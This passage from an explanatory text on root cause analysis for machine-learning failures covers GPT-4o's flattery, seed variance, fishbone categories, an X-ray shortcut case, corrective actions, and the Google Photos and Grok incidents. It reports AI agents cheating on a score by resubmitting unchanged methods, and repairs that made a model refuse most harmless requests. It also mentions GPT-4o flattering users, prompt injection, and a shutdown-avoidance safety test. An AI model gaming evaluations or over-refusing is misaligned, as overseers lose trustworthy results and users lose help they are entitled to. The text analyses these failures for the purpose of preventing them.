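| Memory made the flattery worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect | Unsettled |
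| No required evaluation measured flattery | The company's description of its own process | Documented, effect on the launch unknown |
| Managers launched despite the testers' doubts | The company's description of its own decision | Cause |

No experiment is needed to show that the launch decision was a cause, because the model could not have flattered the public if OpenAI had withheld it. It is less certain that the missing flattery evaluation was a cause. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for misbehaviour such as deception mainly to track progress rather than to block releases, so managers might have overruled a bad flattery score as they overruled the testers.

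Going back to the old version tested the update as a whole, not the individual changes in it. OpenAI says engineers often test small changes separately before combining them. Such tests can miss a problem that occurs only when two changes are combined, which is the kind the company suspects. The following invented figures show what an ablation could establish with three changes.

| Version | Flattering replies |
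|---|---|
| Old model | 5% |
| Feedback reward only | 7% |
| Memory only | 6% |
| Fresher data only | 5% |
| Feedback reward and memory | 29% |
| Feedback reward and fresher data | 8% |
| Memory and fresher data | 7% |
| All three | 30% |

No change looks alarming when added alone. Removing either the feedback reward or memory from the full update brings flattery almost back to the old level, so both would count as causes. Removing the fresher data makes almost no difference, so it would not count as one. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions, but ten changes would take 1,024. With that many, an engineer would have to remove one change at a time, which has the same weakness as the removal test for the forklift.

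### When part of the answer is chance

The table is informative only if training the same version again gives about the same percentages. A number called the *random seed* determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples and often the starting weights, so retraining on unchanged data with a different seed can produce a different network.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. But these networks may behave differently in use, because nothing in the training or the standard test favours one over another. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health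 records.

They distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. In one such case, a network came to rely on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. Any network would need to use the marks to do as well as possible on those images, so retraining with a new seed would not help.

If the engineers retrain the forklift's classifier with five new seeds and all five networks call the pallet a shadow, the investigator should keep looking at the data and objective. If only two do, the original network's mistake was partly due to chance, and asking why somebody chose that seed won't explain it. She can still ask why the tests did not separate the good networks from the bad ones. But even if all five networks fail, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the process fails in at least 55 per cent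 of runs. If all five succeed, the failure rate could still be up to 45 per cent at the same confidence level.

The effect can be large in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the seed. The six versions had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out recordings from the same collection, but their error rates spanned 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice. The version with the lowest error rate on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice. Among Black speakers in a further dataset, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across seeds.

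Ginjala and colleagues then tested why the seed mattered. All runs started from the same weights, so the starting weights could not be the cause. The remaining candidates were the order of the recordings and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They retrained four versions without dropout, and 78 per cent of the variation in their main measure of unequal treatment remained, so dropout was not the main source. They did not conclude that the order of the recordings was the only remaining cause, because they had not controlled the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Their results come from one family of models. More varied training data reduced the effect of the seed on most measures.

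Chance plays a much smaller part in some behaviours. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models on grammar in 3,264 combinations of task and training setup, with three seeds each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.02. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which small language models do worse than random guessing on sentences with a repeated name. The weakness appeared in all nine runs, which varied the seed, the data order or the starting weights. Replacing the repeated name with a different one reduced the weakness every time, so an investigator could accept the repeated name as a cause.

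Model size may also affect how closely training runs agree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones. These results don't establish that two runs of a large model would handle a rare situation alike, and repeating a large training run to find out may exceed the investigation's budget.

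### Should investigators use the method at all?

Alan Card, a patient-safety researcher, argued in 2017 that hospitals should stop using five whys to investigate accidents. In his example, a patient receives somebody else's medicine. One team asks why nobody checked the patient's wristband and ends at a badly designed label printer. Another asks why two patients with similar names shared a room and ends at a culture of cutting corners. Both chains are reasonable, but they lead to different repairs. Card's full tree for the accident has more than 75 causes and contributing factors, so a team that identifies only one or two of them finds less than 3 per cent.

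That percentage counts trivial and important causes alike, and it comes from a single example. He objects more usefully that five whys favours the most distant cause, although a measure close to the harm may prevent more of it. One such measure is a scanner that blocks the medicine until a nurse has scanned the patient's wristband. In the forklift case, lowering the speed limit would probably help sooner than collecting new training images.

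In his essay for O'Reilly, Allspaw objects that asking "why?" easily turns into asking "who?". In his example, a server fails because an engineer misused part of it, and the chain ends with a manager who neglected training. He would instead ask the engineers *how* they wrote and tested the code, and what pressure they were under. At OpenAI, asking "why did you launch it?" leads to the answer that managers overruled the testers. Asking how the decision looked at the time reveals that the numbers were good and the doubts were vague. Such questions are more useful for the people around a model than for the model itself, because its account of its own behaviour is another output that needs checking.

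Allspaw also argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them, because they choose where to start and stop. They do choose, but that does not determine whether the model flatters less when engineers remove the feedback reward.

Defenders reply that five whys takes almost no effort and gets people started. Allspaw rejects this argument because he thinks an easily taught method can still give people a false picture of accidents. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends the method for a "very superficial review of a simple problem" but not as a key technique for safety incidents in complex systems. Paradies, who sells a competing method, asks how anybody can know that a problem is simple before solving it. A chain that ends at "the model learned it" is a good sign that the problem is not simple.

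The low-effort version is safer if the analyst must also list evidence against their own hypothesis or state that they found none. Seegers and colleagues required this of each of their language-model analysts, including the one that used five whys. For the claim that the feedback reward made GPT-4o flatter its users, the entry could have been "This change looked beneficial when tested separately."

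## Cause categories for fishbone diagrams of machine learning failures

A fishbone diagram helps a group think of more hypotheses, which matters because listing the evidence against hypotheses helps only if the right one is among them. Each bone is a category of causes to consider, so a team focused on a faulty machine also has to consider the steel when it reaches "materials". But groups seldom look for causes outside the diagram's categories.

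Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found in *Fault Trees* that people who evaluated a fault tree for the event "a car fails to start" were "quite insensitive" to what it left out. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) reports that when experimenters remove branches, people don't move all of the missing probability to the branch for "all other" causes. A fishbone diagram sorts causes into categories much as a fault tree does, so it probably has the same weakness.

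### The factory's six categories

| Bone | Example in a factory | Nearest match for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | A worn cutting tool | A faulty camera or processor |
| Method | Parts assembled in the wrong order | The training procedure |
| Material | A bad batch of steel | Training data |
| People | An untrained operator | Labellers, engineers, users |
| Measurement | A gauge that reads too high | Labels and tests |
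| Environment | Damp air in the workshop | The place where the system works |

Training data resembles material, but a bad batch of steel spoils one batch of parts, while a bad batch of images can affect anything the finished network does. Labels are harder to place because they fit under both measurement and material. They record a measurement, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the network is also trained on them. Wrong labels can let a bad network pass testing, just as a faulty gauge lets bad parts pass inspection, and they also teach the network the mistake.

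The training objective has no obvious category. "Method" leads a group to ask whether the engineers followed the procedure, but they can follow it exactly and still reward the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI suspects it did when it used thumbs-up ratings from users. Evaluation fits under "measurement", but labels do too, so the group has to divide its attention between them. Changes in use fit worst, because "environment" usually means conditions in the factory, and a network that worked well when development ended can fail two years later because a hospital buys a new scanner.

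### Categories from bug reports, news reports and work steps

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues built a list of causes from programmers' experience in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019). They interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners and read 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum discussions, 149 of which concerned faults specific to neural networks. They sorted the faults into 92 types under five headings: the model's structure, the format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to the programming framework. In a survey of 21 other developers, 95 per cent had met problems with training data.

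The interviews changed the list a great deal. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the written material, and wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once in the written material. Programmers have little reason to ask a forum about a shortage of data, because the answers can't fix it. A team that takes its cause categories from its own bug tracker will probably miss the same causes. The list also has no category for what happens after release.

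Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, work from published reports of harm in the AI Incident Database. An annotator identifies the system's goal, looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, and infers the likely technology and then its likely technical causes of failure, such as "distributional bias". The annotator marks each label as known or only potential. The first 41 incidents averaged 3.78 technical causes each, and 51 per cent of all labels were only potential. That figure includes labels for the systems' goals, which are nearly always known, so the percentage for causes alone is probably higher.

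This gives an investigator a good range of possible causes, but an early wrong guess can spread because annotators consult the labels of similar incidents. Counting causes across the database is also risky because contributors fill in these optional fields inconsistently, as Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

The bones can also be the steps of the work. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, explain that the fishbone's original version for product quality did this, with the steps running from left to right, and suggest that AI companies do the same with their development process. The eleven steps that Schmitt and colleagues list for a network would work as bones: requesting, collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing data, then training, tuning, analysing, deploying and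 validating the model, and finally analysing feedback.

Each of these bones usually has a team that can answer questions about it. The list also includes testing the model on data derived from the training data, a failure that a general brainstorm could easily miss. But neither labelling nor the choice of objective has its own step. Schmitt and colleagues recommend going back through their table after a failure in the field, though they acknowledge that the method still needs a proof of concept.

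Koessler and Schuett also apply the fishbone to catastrophes that have not happened, so they have to work out the categories by reasoning. For a safety test in which a model might avoid being shut down, they suggest categories for the model's dangerous capabilities, the researchers and the test procedure. One of their prompts is whether there are moments when nobody is watching, such as a shift change. They recommend the method partly because it takes little time, and warn that a group that misses a category also misses the causes in it.

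### Do two people choose the same category?

A count of failures by heading means little if two investigators would put the same failure under different headings. In the study by Humbatova and colleagues, 111 of the 1,059 documents, or about 10 per cent, needed a meeting to settle the label. This figure probably understates disagreement about faults, because most of the documents were irrelevant and it is easier to agree on discarding a document than on naming a fault. In the interviews, two evaluators agreed more easily on a fault's name than on whether there was a fault. They gave the same passage different labels only 6 times, but in 196 of the 297 labelled passages, only one of them had marked a fault at all.

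Agreement between raters on how to categorise language-model failures ranges from almost perfect to almost none. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorts failures reported by users of open-source models into 27 root causes. After practising together on 50 cases, its raters reached a Cohen's kappa above 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 mistakes by automated judges into seven categories and agreed on 29. The paper attributes this agreement to category definitions that refer to observable behaviour.

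*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) studied a less observable category, in which a model identifies a necessary detail in a maths problem and then drops or misuses it. A language model inspected 2,316 answers from twelve models. Half of the wrong answers fitted more than one category, but the procedure assigned each answer only to the first category that matched. Changing the order of the categories moved the share of failures attributed to dropped or misused details from 26 to 76 per cent.

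The inspecting model and native speakers of the eleven languages agreed on which answers were correct (kappa 0.93) but hardly at all on which answers belonged in the category (0.09). Two rounds of human raters agreed moderately (0.66). When Beesetty gave the inspecting model the human raters' exact instructions, its agreement with the second round rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so most of the disagreement came from the wording of the instructions.

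Some of the supposed reasoning failures came from faulty test questions. Two translations of a problem had lost a clause that the reference answer depended on, and the inspecting model classified the mismatch as a reasoning failure. An evaluation branch on the fishbone diagram would have given a group a reason to check the question as well as the answer.

### A working set

The categories below combine these lists. Each category has a question that investigators can answer from records, because vague headings such as "poor data quality" can lead to disagreement.

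| Bone | Question | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which cases did it contain, and from where? | Humbatova and colleagues; Schmitt and colleagues |
| Labels | Who assigned them, and by what rule? | Humbatova and colleagues, mostly from interviews |
| Objective | What did training reward? | Humbatova and colleagues, under "loss function" |
| Model and preprocessing | What did the network receive, and what had earlier steps removed? | Humbatova and colleagues |
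| Evaluation | How did the test cases differ from the training cases? | Schmitt and colleagues |
| Changed use | What is different where the system works now? | Schmitt and colleagues; Pittaras and McGregor, under "concept drift" |
| Hardware and other software | Which devices and programs handled the data? | Humbatova and colleagues |
| People and organisation | Who made the decisions, and what did they know? | Koessler and Schuett |

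For an AI agent, the group should add a bone for its tools, permissions and instructions. A cause can go on several bones. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) assigns several of Humbatova's fault types to a single repair where necessary, and one faulty program in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) has four fault types.

Group members can check for missing categories by writing down possible causes before they see the category list. Any cause that fits none of the categories needs a new one.

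### A classifier that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the images without pneumonia from the two training institutions and 77 per cent of those from Indiana.

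The head of the fish is therefore "the classifier did much worse in Indiana than in its own test".

| Bone | Candidate cause | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH's | Tested by experiment |
| Labels | Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility | Documented, effect not measured |
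| Objective | Training rewarded the right label, whichever part of the image gave it away | True of most classifiers, so it explains little |
| Model and preprocessing | The images were shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes fine detail | Documented, effect not measured |
| Evaluation | The original test images came from the same institutions as the training images | Shown by the comparison with Indiana |
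| Changed use | Indiana's patients were all outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients | Documented, effect not separated |
| Hardware and other software | Scanners and image processing left traces of the institution in the image | The traces exist, their separate effect is unknown |
| People and organisation | The researchers learned only afterwards that Mount Sinai's departments used different makes of scanner | Documented, effect unknown |

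The evaluation bone matters in any such case. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* points out that developers often overlook poor performance on images from other sources because they test on images from the same source as the training data.

Without the last column, the eight candidates would look equally likely. Counting the entries on each bone would not help rank them, since the count depends on how finely the group divides its categories. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of a fault tree to be more important when they saw it split into two branches. Separate bones for training data and labels could have the same effect.

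### Two bones together

A fishbone diagram also doesn't show that several causes had to combine, which is the most important feature of this failure. A separate network identified the institution correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The classifier could use the institution as a shortcut only because the two sets of images looked different and also had different rates of pneumonia. Ranking the images by institution alone gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

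The shortcut raised the test score because the test images came from the same two institutions as the training images, but it did not help on images from Indiana. A group can look for such combinations of causes by taking the bones in pairs and asking whether either cause would have mattered without the other. Eight bones make 28 pairs, which is manageable, but 20 individual candidate causes would make 190.

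Zech and colleagues tested the effect of unequal pneumonia rates. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and varied the split of pneumonia cases between the two sites while keeping the overall rate at 5 per cent.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, same institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
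| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the gap between the familiar institutions and Indiana almost disappears, even though the images still came from two recognisable sources. The researchers changed the rates at each source while holding the overall rate and the number of patients constant, and the outcome changed, so unequal rates are a finding rather than a candidate cause.

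The experiment shows that unequal pneumonia rates inflated the test score, but it is weaker evidence that they made the classifier worse in Indiana. Between the first row and the balanced one, the score at the familiar institutions falls by 0.16, while Indiana's rises by 0.09. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap.

The other candidate causes need separate tests. The metal token that radiographers place in the image to mark left or right is an obvious candidate, since its appearance differed between institutions. But covering the token would not have hidden the image's source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it. To test the labels, an investigator could have the same radiologists relabel a sample from both institutions by one rule. If the difference in pneumonia rates shrank,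 the labelling rule helped to create the shortcut, and if it stayed the same, the difference is probably due to the patients.

Similar failures elsewhere are a reason to add a candidate cause to the diagram, but they can't confirm it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that classifiers for COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers had expected training images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, but classifiers trained on those images also did well in their own tests and poorly elsewhere. An investigator with a new X-ray failure should put "traces of the hospital" on the diagram even if all the training images came from one region. She still has to check whether this classifier used them, for example by comparing its scores for patients with the same diagnosis whose images came from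 different scanners.

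## Corrective actions after the analysis, weak and strong

A *corrective action* is a change meant to keep a failure from recurring. If an investigator confirms that an X-ray classifier relied on traces of the hospital, the company could warn radiologists, retrain the network, or block it from reading images from hospitals where nobody has tested it. Hospitals have a scale for judging how likely a corrective action is to work.

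### The action hierarchy

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, developed the *action hierarchy* in 2001 from a scale used in worker safety. It ranks actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The examples below come from the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), which recommends the hierarchy to hospitals.

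| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that fits only the right device; one model of medication pump throughout the hospital; fewer steps in a process |
| Intermediate | Two nurses who each calculate a dose independently; computer alerts about drug interactions; checklists |
| Weaker | One person who reviews another's calculation; warning labels; new policies; training |

Two people check a dose in both the intermediate and the weaker example, but they work independently only in the intermediate one. A nurse who sees a colleague's answer first is more likely to accept it. The scale is not entirely consistent, since it lists "tangible involvement by leadership" among the stronger actions even though that depends on people too.

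The National Patient Safety Foundation wants every investigation to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. It accepts weaker actions as temporary measures and considers training and policies often necessary but seldom sufficient alone. Retraining a nurse after a mistake may stop her from repeating it, but her colleagues can still make the same mistake under the same conditions.

### How often investigations end in weak actions

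In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018), Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues applied the scale to all 227 investigations of the most serious incidents in the public hospitals of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8 per cent were strong, 44 per cent medium and 48 per cent weak. Nearly three quarters of the investigations (165) produced no strong recommendation.

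Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, used the same scale for public hospitals in Hong Kong. TapRooT's *Research on Root Cause Analysis Effectiveness in a Healthcare Setting*, a page from a company that sells an investigation method, quotes their results as 2 per cent strong, 15 per cent medium and 82 per cent weak. (It gives a total of 658 recommendations, but its counts add up to 760.)

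*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 investigations that one American teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Teams proposed solutions in 106 of them. Training was the most common type of solution (20 per cent), followed by process changes (19.6 per cent) and reminders of existing policy (15.2 per cent). After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team found the hospital's counting policy "effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed to re-emphasise it at staff meetings. Surgical teams kept leaving objects in patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital investigated each case.

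Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events recurred because the solutions were weak. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group, and a hospital that performs 35,000 operations a year would probably see some repeats whatever it did. These studies grade recommendations by type and do not measure their results. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 studies, found none with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of the studies, local managers rated 84 per cent of 277 completed actions as having made things better or much better, but they were judging changes in their own hospitals. The ranking is therefore based more on experience in safety engineering than on measured recurrence in hospitals.

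Peerally, Carr and colleagues argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017) that hospitals adopted the method without enough attention to what makes it work in the industries it came from, and without adapting it to health care. Weak remedies are one of eight problems they identify, along with poor investigations, political interference and poor feedback. An AI company that borrowed only the action hierarchy would repeat the hospitals' mistake.

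### Where the usual remedies belong

The hierarchy was designed for organisations where people make the mistakes, so ranking a remedy for a learned component requires some justification. A useful test is whether the remedy would prevent harm if the model made the same mistake again.

| Remedy | Would it prevent harm if the model repeated the mistake? | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | Only if the user acts on it | Weaker |
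| Changed system prompt | No | Weaker |
| More training examples | No | None until somebody retrains the model |
| Retraining | No | Depends on the tests |
| Added filter | Often | Intermediate |
| Narrower domain, stated in the manual | Only if users comply | Weaker |
| Narrower domain, enforced by the system | Yes, outside the permitted domain | Stronger |
| Removal of the function | Yes | Stronger |
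| Independent mechanism | Yes, within its design limits | Stronger |

The original scale includes warnings, and there is no reason to rank them higher for AI, because a line under every answer telling readers to check important information looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Changing it is much like sending staff a memo, because nothing forces the model to follow the new instructions. Unlike a memo, the prompt reaches the model every time, and an engineer can measure the effect of a change within hours. This makes changing the prompt a good stopgap, and OpenAI used it as one when GPT-4o began flattering its users. But a long conversation or a determined user can still outweigh the instructions.

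A filter is similar to the computer alerts at the intermediate level. The model still makes the mistake, but the filter blocks some of the faulty outputs. The share it blocks depends on its miss rate and on whether it fails on the same inputs as the model.

Narrowing the domain of use can be a weak or a strong action. A warning in the forklift's manual against using it around pallets in black film is weak, because it is only a policy. Preventing the forklift from starting outside warehouses that the company has checked for black film is a forcing function, which is strong if the check is simple. Using a second neural network to decide whether a warehouse is suitable only adds a filter, so it does not count as strong.

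An independent mechanism prevents the harm without relying on the model's output. A speed limiter that keeps the forklift slow enough for its ultrasonic sensor to stop it in time would protect the pallet however the classifier labelled it. Likewise, an AI agent whose account is limited to $100 per transfer cannot send $10,000 at once, whatever it writes about the approval rules. The sensor can still fail, and the agent can still make many $100 transfers, but an analyst can list these possibilities and estimate their probabilities with the usual methods.

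### Why retraining is hard to place

Training people is a weak action because people forget what they learned and eventually leave. By this reasoning, retraining a network looks like a strong action, since it changes the system itself, the new weights stay as they are, and every copy can receive them.

Adjusting a neural network to correct one failure also changes the rest of the system's behaviour. When a mechanic fits a strainer to an oil pump, the machine's other parts work as before. But a network uses most of its weights for every input, so an adjustment that corrects errors on one kind of image can cause them on another.

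Suppose the forklift's old classifier misses 40 of 60 test pallets in black film and 1 per cent of all other pallets. After retraining with more images of black film, it misses only 2 of the 60, but 2.5 per cent of the others. If one pallet in 500 has black film, the overall miss rate rises from 1.1 to 2.5 per cent. Engineers who tested only black film would report a success even though the forklift would hit more pallets than before.

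Retraining should count as a weaker action until tests have covered both the original failure and everything the model did well before. Even then, it is an intermediate action at best, because protection still depends entirely on the model getting the answer right.

### Google Photos and the missing label

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a friend, both Black, into an album labelled "Gorillas". Google apologised, removed the label, and said it was working on longer-term improvements, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

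In January 2018 the magazine Wired searched a collection of 40,000 images in the app. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked these terms. When the New York Times tried the app in 2023, it still could not find gorillas.

Removing a label is a strong action by the test above, since an app that never displays the word cannot attach it to a person. But strength on this scale does not account for lost features or whether the classifier itself improves. Users could no longer search for several kinds of animal, and the block did nothing to improve the classifier, which could still mislabel people with the remaining labels.

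The case does not show that Google was unable to fix the classifier. The company may have had a much better one by 2023 and kept the block because it decided that a single repeat of the error would do more harm than the missing search term. Outsiders cannot tell, because the block hides both the classifier's mistakes and its improvements.

### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

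On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update to the code that feeds the chatbot, which was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The company said it ran ablations to find the instructions responsible. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people.

A review that employees cannot bypass is a fairly strong action against unauthorised changes. But xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, and review offers little protection against a change that the reviewers approve. In a fault tree for "Grok posts extremist content", unauthorised and approved changes would sit under an OR gate, and the May remedy blocked only the unauthorised ones. An automatic test of Grok's replies before any new prompt or code went live could have covered both.

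xAI did not mention a bypassed review in its account of July, so that account does not show that the May remedies failed at their own task. Publishing the prompts helped outsiders notice a newly added instruction about politically incorrect claims. The monitoring team has the weakest record because, if it was in place by July, it did not prevent the update from staying live for 16 hours.

### Evidence that retraining can work

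The best evidence for retraining is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme published in August. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce each of ten kinds of failure, including deception, inventing claims that a source does not support, and agreeing with a user's false belief. The models they repaired were small, with about two to seven billion weights. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one processor.

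Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1.00. The overall score for each failure was the geometric mean of these improvements across three to five tests, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve any one of them. Methods were also rejected if they clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

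The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every failure, the highest-ranked method also beat the unrepaired model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in simulated conversations they outperformed the unrepaired model on almost every failure.

These results suggest that retraining can do more than move errors elsewhere, but they also show that errors can move when only one test guides the work. In one experiment, the agents could see their score on only one test of *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap in one and widened it by 11.9 per cent in the other.

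In another experiment, agents trained a model to refuse harmful requests and saw their score on a single test. On one such test, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, while the other methods closed 28.6 per cent. The worst method left the model answering only 6 per cent of harmless requests. Without a separate check for refusals of harmless requests, the methods that caused this problem would have looked like the best repairs.

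The check on general abilities could also miss moderate damage, because it rejected a method only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the repaired model lay below the original model's result. On a 500-question test where the original model scores 70 per cent, the interval extends about four percentage points each way, so a three-point drop would pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed harm to other abilities and did not test whether the repairs persist after further training on other tasks.

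Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that nobody detects. Chen and colleagues consider their setting safer because tests fixed in advance, not human opinion, decide whether a repair works. That is reasonable for failures with several established tests, but after an accident an investigator usually has one recorded failure and has to build the tests herself.

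### Checking that a repair worked

The National Patient Safety Foundation distinguishes two ways to measure a corrective action. A *process measure* confirms that somebody carried it out, and an *outcome measure* shows whether it had the intended effect. "All forklifts have the new classifier" is a process measure, and it would be met even if the classifier missed every pallet.

To measure whether a corrective action worked, the investigator starts with a *regression set*, a collection of past failures that engineers run through every new version. It should contain the raw recording from the incident, the correct result, and the settings needed to replay it. The old version has to fail on this recording, or the test does not reproduce the accident. If the engineers trained the new version on that recording, a pass may show only that the network has memorised it, so the investigator also needs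 cases that were not used in training.

She gets these by collecting nearby variants, such as other pallets in black film, other distances and angles, dimmer light, and dark green film. She should keep some kinds of variant out of training altogether. If the new classifier recognises black film from every angle but misses dark green film, the underlying weakness remains even though the engineers have fixed the original example.

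She looks for side effects by running both versions on the same ordinary inputs and listing those where their outputs differ. Suppose that on 2,000 images the new version corrects 12 old mistakes and makes 20 new ones. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, and if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time. The 20 images with new mistakes are still worth examining, because if 15 of them show people crouching, the repair has created a new hazard.

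The number of trials depends on the claim she wants to make. The calculation is the same as for the approaches to a No Entry sign.

| Claim: fails in fewer than | Trials without a failure, 95% confidence | Trials without a failure, 99% confidence | Trials with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |

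The trials have to resemble the cases the system will encounter in use. As with the sign, successive images of one pallet do not count as separate trials. If a language model picks its words at random, running one question 299 times supports a claim about that question only.

A bad version can also pass by chance if enough versions are tested. Suppose the engineers retrain the classifier ten times and every version has a true failure rate of 1 in 100. Each has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, so there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does. Chen and colleagues found AI agents trying something similar in the August study. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The remedy is to test the chosen version once more, on cases that were not used to choose it.

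Waiting to see whether the accident happens again is a much slower test. If the fault caused an average of one collision a year across the fleet, there is a 37 per cent chance of a year without one even if the repair did nothing. The chance of going three years without one is 5 per cent, if the fleet and its work stay the same.
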